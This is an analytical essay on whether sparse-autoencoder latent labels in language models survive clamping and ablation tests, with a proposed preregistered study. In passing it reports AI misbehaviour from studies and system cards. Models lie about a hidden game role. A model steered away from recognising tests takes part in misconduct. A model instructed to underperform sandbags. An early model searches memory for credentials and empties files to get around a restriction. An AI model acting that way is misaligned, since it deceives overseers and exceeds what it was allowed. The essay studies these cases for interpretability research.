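Negative results about SAEs do get published, although most don't test the feature interpretation that a clamping demonstration is meant to support. The closest to the original demonstration is an attempt to repeat it on Llama 3.1 8B with the Eiffel Tower instead of the Golden Gate Bridge. The experimenters found a middle-layer latent whose top-activating texts clearly referred to the tower and whose highest recorded activation was 4.77. They took a clamping range of five to ten times the maximum from Anthropic's work, which would be about 24 to 48 for this latent, but almost any strength above 20 made the model produce gibberish.

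Weaker pushes worked on some prompts and not on others:

| Prompt | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| A request for business ideas | No obvious effect | The model mentions the Eiffel Tower |

A researcher could choose one cell from each row and publish two convincing examples and no failures. The experimenters instead looked for the best single strength, about twice the latent's natural maximum, and tested it on 400 prompts. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, the answers averaged 1.03 for the presence of the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The combined score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a written instruction to mention the tower.

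Clamping the latent instead of adding a fixed amount helped somewhat, as did penalizing repeated words. So the demonstration can be reproduced, but on this model it is much less reliable than a few chosen outputs would suggest. Claude 3 Sonnet may tolerate larger interventions, so the result can't be used to estimate how often Anthropic's clamps failed.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a clearer failure in *The Secret Agenda*. They gave language models a secret role in a party game where admitting the role would probably mean losing. In one version, Llama 3.3 70B was the "Slugmaster" and falsely claimed to be a Snail. The researchers searched for latents with labels about deception and turned more than 100 of them up, and also down as far as their tool allowed. The model kept lying. Adjusting a latent for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool itself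 worked.

The deception labels may still accurately describe what the latents respond to. These latents were seldom active while the models lied, which suggests that they respond to texts *about* deception. Turning down an inactive latent changes nothing, and turning it up couldn't have shown much because the model was already lying. Templeton and colleagues had warned that knowing about lies is different from lying. The study is a good reason not to assume that a latent labeled "deception" can be used to control dishonesty, but it is a weaker test of whether the label is wrong.

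DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and give no success rates for individual latents. Their headline result, that all 38 models lied at least once, also has a selection problem. The number of trials ranged from 2 to 30, and a model that lies 20% of the time has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials, by the same calculation as for the best of ten clamps. Their appendix lists Grok 3 as lying in 2 of 10 trials, and it counts towards the 38 as much as a model that lied every time.

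In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the most influential negative result, which concerned detection rather than clamping. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways absent from the detector's training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A single latent couldn't fit the training examples, and a combination of about 20 latents fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of request. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

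This result suggests that the SAEs had no single latent that reliably tracked harmful intent. It concerns what latents respond to, so it doesn't show that clamping a latent labeled "harmful intent" would fail. The team also suggests that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the SAEs could be working as intended. The results still contributed to the team's decision to lower the priority of SAE research.

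*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the group's results became "substantially more negative" between an early post and the full paper. SAE probes didn't consistently beat simpler methods, even in the difficult conditions where the researchers had hoped for an advantage. Early reports can therefore be too favourable even when researchers are willing to correct them publicly.

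### How many failures are missing?

Nobody appears to have measured how many clamping experiments fail and remain unpublished. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, states that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. It says this happens across the sciences because papers about failures get rejected, take time to write and receive few citations. These reasons are plausible, but the paper gives no counts. The bias in clamping demonstrations is therefore an inference from incentives and other sciences, and its size is unknown.

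There is some indirect evidence that failures go unreported. Smith and colleagues released their findings as informal notes because they didn't consider them a good fit for a paper. If a large, well-known team handles a careful negative result this way, smaller failures, such as an afternoon of clamps that produced nothing, are probably never made public. Some null results about steering do get published, though. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen reported a screen of 50 latents that found no further clean switch.

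Reproducibility checks test whether results can be reproduced, not whether they were selectively reported. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent re-run 30 pieces of interpretability research. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, but AI agents had produced 20 of the 30, and many of the failures were missing packages or code that didn't run. Re-running the code did sometimes expose undisclosed selection. In one project, the AI researcher had computed its main correlation on only some of the examples. The replication gave 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66, so in this case the selection had made the result look worse.

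Medicine and psychology have tackled selective reporting with registries and preregistration, in which researchers record a study before they know its result, so that others can see which studies were never published. Interpretability researchers have an easier way to estimate how often clamping works, because an SAE is already a complete list of the latents that someone could test. Anyone can draw a random sample from a public SAE, clamp every latent in it and report all the outcomes, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did with 9,600 latents. The resulting success rate doesn't depend on what other researchers left unpublished. This method can't assess a particular demonstration on a private model, because only Anthropic can say, for example, how many prompts, strengths and samples its researchers tried before the model announced that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

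## What would a test of the whole claim look like?

Clamping a random sample of latents would show only how often labels predict the effects of a clamp. To test the use claim, researchers would also have to remove the latents and see what changes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that an intervention can show that a component matters to a behaviour without showing what it does there. They advise researchers to state what operation they think the component performs, then predict which quantities should change and which should stay the same. A study of 100 latents from an open model with a public SAE could follow that advice.

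### Writing the predictions first

The researchers list every latent that activates at least occasionally on ordinary text and draw 100 at random. They keep the dictionary's existing labels, however poor.

They then test three labels for each latent: the original, a rival that another labeller writes from the same top texts, and a random label borrowed from a different latent in the sample. For each label, someone who hasn't seen any steered text writes down what should happen and on which prompts.

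The rival interpretation has to differ from the original in at least one prediction. For the bridge latent, the rival could be "San Francisco landmarks". The latent is faintly active in a sentence about Alcatraz. Ablating it there should make the word "Alcatraz" less likely if the rival is right, and should have little effect if the original is right.

A case in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) shows why the order matters. While working on a coding task, an early version of the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials, and a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Turning the latent up strongly suppressed this behaviour, often because the model refused the task as unsafe, whereas the label would presumably predict an increase. Turning the latent down also suppressed the search, because the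 model then stuck to ordinary methods.

Anthropic suggests that the latent carries both the idea of a risky act and a negative connotation, which can trigger a refusal when the latent is strongly clamped. This may well be right, but the explanation came after the result and fits either an increase or a decrease. Researchers could test it by predicting the strength at which refusals should take over in the next transcript.

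### Clamping and ablating the same latents

On 40 new prompts where the latent is off, the researchers clamp it to its median active value, its natural maximum, and two, five and ten times that maximum. Only the first two settings count as natural. The other three show where the effect begins if it requires a larger value, such as five times the maximum. Because clamping to natural values rarely changes the model's most likely answer, they also record the probability of the predicted words.

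The choice of clamping strengths is part of the claim. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this point about interventions in general: an explanation that holds when researchers swap 10% of its variables may not hold when they swap half.

At each strength, the researchers repeat the run with pushes of the same length along two random directions, a neighbouring latent and an unrelated latent. The random directions show the effect of size, as in the steering grid, and the neighbour shows whether any push towards the topic would have worked. Unrelated latents can have unexpected effects. In *Can SAE Steering Reveal Sandbagging?*, an informal experiment on a model instructed to underperform, latents with relevant labels restored some of the model's performance, but so did a latent for Japanese emoticons.

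On another 40 prompts, where the latent is naturally active, the researchers ablate it. For comparison, they ablate a different latent that contributes equally to the model's activity on those prompts. If ablating the first latent has no effect, another latent may be compensating for it. The researchers therefore also ablate its closest neighbours, once with the latent in place and once with it removed. The two runs will differ if the neighbours were compensating for the latent, but not if the latent affects the model only at artificial strengths.

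A positive result needs the comparison just as much. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, while birds with permanent damage to that region soon recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, so it makes the region seem more important to singing than it is. Ablating a latent during a computation could mislead in the same way.

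Judges then read a label and a pair of continuations, without knowing which latent the researchers removed, and pick the continuation that has lost more of what the label predicts. A label passes if they pick correctly on at least 28 of the 40 prompts, either when the latent is removed alone or when its neighbours are removed too. It fails if removing the latent damages the rest of the text more than the comparison removal does. Otherwise, a label could pass just because the model needs its latent for any fluent answer.

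The researchers publish the sample, predictions, prompts and pass rule before the first run, and publish every output afterwards. Each step tests a different explanation for why a clamp succeeded.

| Possible explanation of a success | Step that tests it |
|---|---|
| The researchers showed their best latents | Random sample |
| The label would have fitted almost any output | Written predictions and random labels |
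| Another label fits equally well | Rival labels |
| Only an extreme push has the effect | Clamps at natural values |
| Any push of that size has the effect | Random directions |
| Any push towards the topic has the effect | Neighbouring latents |
| The model doesn't rely on the latent | Ablation, alone and with neighbours |
| The researchers chose a prompt that worked | New prompts |
| The judges saw what they expected | Judges who don't know the condition |
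| The result was the best of many attempts | Publication of every output |

### What 100 latents could show

A judge who guesses will be right on 28 or more of 40 prompts 0.8% of the time. Each label has two chances to pass, so a meaningless label will pass at most 1.7% of the time. If a correct label lets the judge choose correctly on 80% of prompts, it will pass a single test 96% of the time. If the effect is subtler and the judge is right on only 70% of prompts, the label will pass a single test 58% of the time.

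Suppose that 60 of the 100 original labels pass. The exact 95% interval for the share that would pass in the whole dictionary is 50% to 70%. The result therefore rules out both a dictionary in which nearly all the labels pass and one in which few do, but not much else. Asiaee gives a conservative formula for planning the sample size. To estimate a share to within ε with error probability δ, one needs

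n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives 738 latents. Halving the margin quadruples the number. *The price of knowing how a network computes (2026)* derives a similar rule for claims about circuits: the amount of testing a claim needs grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold that would make it false.

The pass rate for the original labels means little without the other two.

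| Original labels that pass | Rival labels | Random labels | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 2 | Most labels describe something the model uses, and do so better than the rivals |
| 60 | 55 | 2 | The labels have the right topic, but their exact wording has little support |
| 60 | 55 | 50 | The test is too easy |
| 20 | 50 | 2 | The model uses many of the latents, but the original labels describe them badly |
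| 12 | 8 | 2 | Few labels pass, or the test misses most real use |

These rates also allow an estimate of how many labels are right. Let q be the share of original labels that pass, s the pass rate for right labels and f the pass rate for wrong ones. Then

share right = (q − f) / (s − f)

With q = 0.60 and s = 0.96, about 62% of the labels are right if wrong labels pass as rarely as random ones, at 2%. The estimate is 56% if they pass as often as the rivals in the first row, at 15%, and 12% if they pass as often as those in the second row, at 55%. The 12% estimate is too low if many of the rivals are themselves right, as a broader label can be. Still, the same 60 passes can support very different conclusions, depending mostly on how plausible the wrong labels are.

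Comparing the labels latent by latent is more sensitive than comparing totals. Suppose the original label passes for 60 latents and the rival for 40, with both passing for 30. Their results then differ on 40 latents, and only the original passes for 30 of those. If neither kind of label were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

The value of s is still a guess, but researchers could measure it by planting cases where they know the answer, as Liu and Chen did with their hidden pathways. They could plant some directions that the model depends on and others that affect it only far above the natural range. If they tested 20 of the second kind and all failed, the 95% interval for the pass rate would run from zero to 17%. The value of a clamp depends on how often a wrong label succeeds, and this test would help settle that.

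Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from assumptions rather than sample size. Lin and Liu ask researchers who make causal claims to list their assumptions, stress-test at least one and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. An important assumption here is that the ablated neighbours include any backup for the latent. Researchers could run the test with five neighbours and again with 50. If many more labels passed with 50, the result with five would have understated how many latents the model uses.

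### How existing standards compare

Intervention scoring most resembles the clamping half of the study. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Paulo and colleagues added it to a system for automatically labelling millions of latents, and it picked up latents that activation-based scores had missed. It can cover far more latents than this design, but it tests only the effect claim, as does the three-way choice that Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave their judge.

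Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced, tests whether an explanation leaves anything out. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)* describes the method as replacing a model's activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checking that the model's behaviour stays the same. If the only information later layers get from the bridge latent is how strongly the bridge is present, then replacing its value on one passage about the bridge with its value on another passage that is equally about the bridge should not change the output. A change would suggest that the latent also carries other information, such as whether the passage is a question.

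This would be a good addition to the study, but it can't replace ablation. If the model ignores a latent, swapping its values changes nothing, so any label for it would pass perfectly.

Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler causal model. For the bridge label, the simple model could have one variable, equal to 1 if the bridge is the topic and 0 if not, and a rule that makes the output mention the bridge when the variable is 1. In Asiaee's notation, τ translates the network's states into those of the simple model, and ω translates an intervention I on the simple model into one on the network. For an input X, the two should agree:

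τ(State(network, X, ω(I))) ≈ State(simple model, X, I)

In practice, researchers run many interchange interventions and report how often the outputs agree. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, by Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, has a related aim and sets out axioms for when a description of a network's parts also approximates the whole network.

Causal abstraction is stricter than a clamping demonstration because the explanation has to predict the results of many interventions, including those that should have no effect. But the score depends on the translation between the explanation and the model. Researchers who train the translation to make the outputs agree can run into the same problem as DAS, which found effective directions even in a component with random weights. An SAE has an advantage here because it fixes each direction before the test.

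Mechanistic Validity (2026), an online framework for judging claims about the insides of neural networks, has five tiers, from "proposed" to "validated". According to its *Verdicts* page, a claim can leave the lowest tier only if disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour by more than a random control of the same size, so successful clamps alone would not be enough, however many there were. Its *Case Study* of SAE latents places the typical latent between "proposed" and "causally suggestive", the two lowest tiers. The main open questions it identifies are whether a different method or a second training run finds the same latents, and whether the label beats its alternatives.

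That rating is a reasonable judgement of the usual evidence, but it isn't a measurement, and some of the case study's details are wrong or out of date. The case study describes the bridge latent's output as incoherent at 10× and above, but Claude identified itself as the bridge at 10×. It also says that researchers don't track a model's other capabilities at each strength, but Anthropic had done so for 29 latents in 2024.

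The framework may also require too much of the SAE. The model could still use a direction that one training run finds and another splits in two. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual latents can vary between SAEs while the spaces they span together remain stable. The study of 100 latents tests whether labels are better than their alternatives but does not address the other two gaps.

### A system card with random latents as controls

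Some of these controls now appear in the reports that accompany commercial models. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* examined whether the model behaves well in safety tests partly because it recognises them as tests. The researchers used ten latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream", and four directions computed from contrasting prompts. They steered the model by subtracting a fixed amount of each direction at every token, rather than by clamping.

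On 100 prompts designed to elicit misconduct, more than 80% of the unsteered model's responses included a remark that it might be in a test, and none involved misconduct. Subtracting any of the 14 directions significantly reduced these remarks. Subtracting some of them raised misconduct from zero to between 1% and 5%, and in the most extreme cases to 8% or 9%. Subtracting ten random latents at the same length reduced the remarks by less and led to no misconduct.

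The results with random latents make it unlikely that the size of the intervention alone caused the misconduct, but they don't establish that the labelled latents represent being in a test. Subtracting "fake or suspicious content" might make the model more trusting, and in longer simulated conversations the extra misconduct was passive compliance with harmful instructions. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't rule out directions that mix awareness of tests with alignment, although it finds this less likely given what the latents respond to. Testing a rival label with its own prediction could have helped separate these explanations. The researchers had also tuned the steering strengths by hand, looking for large effects that left the text coherent.

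They then looked for a connection to behaviour without any intervention, which most clamping studies don't do. In 1,000 unsteered answers from an earlier version of the model, four of the latents predicted misconduct slightly better than chance, even among answers that didn't mention a test. Anthropic stresses that the relationship was weak. A correlation can't show that the model uses the latents, but this one was measured at their natural values. Ablating them on the same prompts would have been a more direct test.

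### Cost, and whether the standard is too strict

Testing the 100 latents would require about 124,000 continuations: 100,000 under a clamp or its controls, 16,000 with latents removed, and 8,000 without any intervention. That is roughly ten times as many as in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's screen of 50 latents. Elsewhere, they limited a run to 2,000 answers from Llama so that it would finish within ten hours on a laptop. At that rate, the whole study would take up to 26 days, though short continuations would make it much faster.

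With large models, compute can limit the sample size. When Anthropic tested its 29 latents, it wrote that a bigger sample to reduce the noise would have been "computationally prohibitive". Researchers can save runs by stopping early, but an ordinary confidence interval isn't valid if they check it repeatedly and stop when it looks favourable. Asiaee describes intervals that remain valid under constant checking. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than a simpler one.

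Strict tests may reject most interpretations, but some claims about mechanisms do pass them. In *What Would Falsify It? (2026)*, which concerns claims about how models explain themselves, three kinds of evidence looked positive at first, but all three failed once each had a suitable control. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud rejected 13 of 15 hypotheses about small recurrent networks using thresholds fixed in advance. Predictions from the mechanism that Bugaud studied in detail held up on 300 new networks, and disabling that mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 trials. Language models are much messier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* estimates that even a whole circuit typically explains only 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, so the study of 100 latents requires only a detectable contribution from each latent, not a complete explanation.

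The objection is right about people who only want to change a model's output. They need reliable effects with few side effects, and can select latents for that directly, whether or not the latents' labels are true. Wang and colleagues, for example, improved steering by about 52% over the best earlier selection method by choosing latents for their effect on the next token. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to identify well-behaved latents before steering, using statistics such as how closely other latents crowd a latent's direction. Duan measured 300 latents in each of four models. On new texts, the latents predicted to behave best had more consistent effects and fewer side effects in GPT-2, but each of the other three models showed a clear improvement in at most one of these.

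Reading a latent as a sign of what the model is doing requires more evidence. Anthropic used latents this way to search Mythos Preview's training transcripts for worrying behaviour. In one transcript, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. A latent can be useful for picking out transcripts for a person to read, whatever role it plays in the model. But Anthropic also describes the model as getting around a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". For this description to help explain what the model did, later layers would have to use the latent as its label suggests. If they do, ablating the latent just before the model empties the files should change how often the model empties them, and by more than ablating another latent with an equally large contribution.
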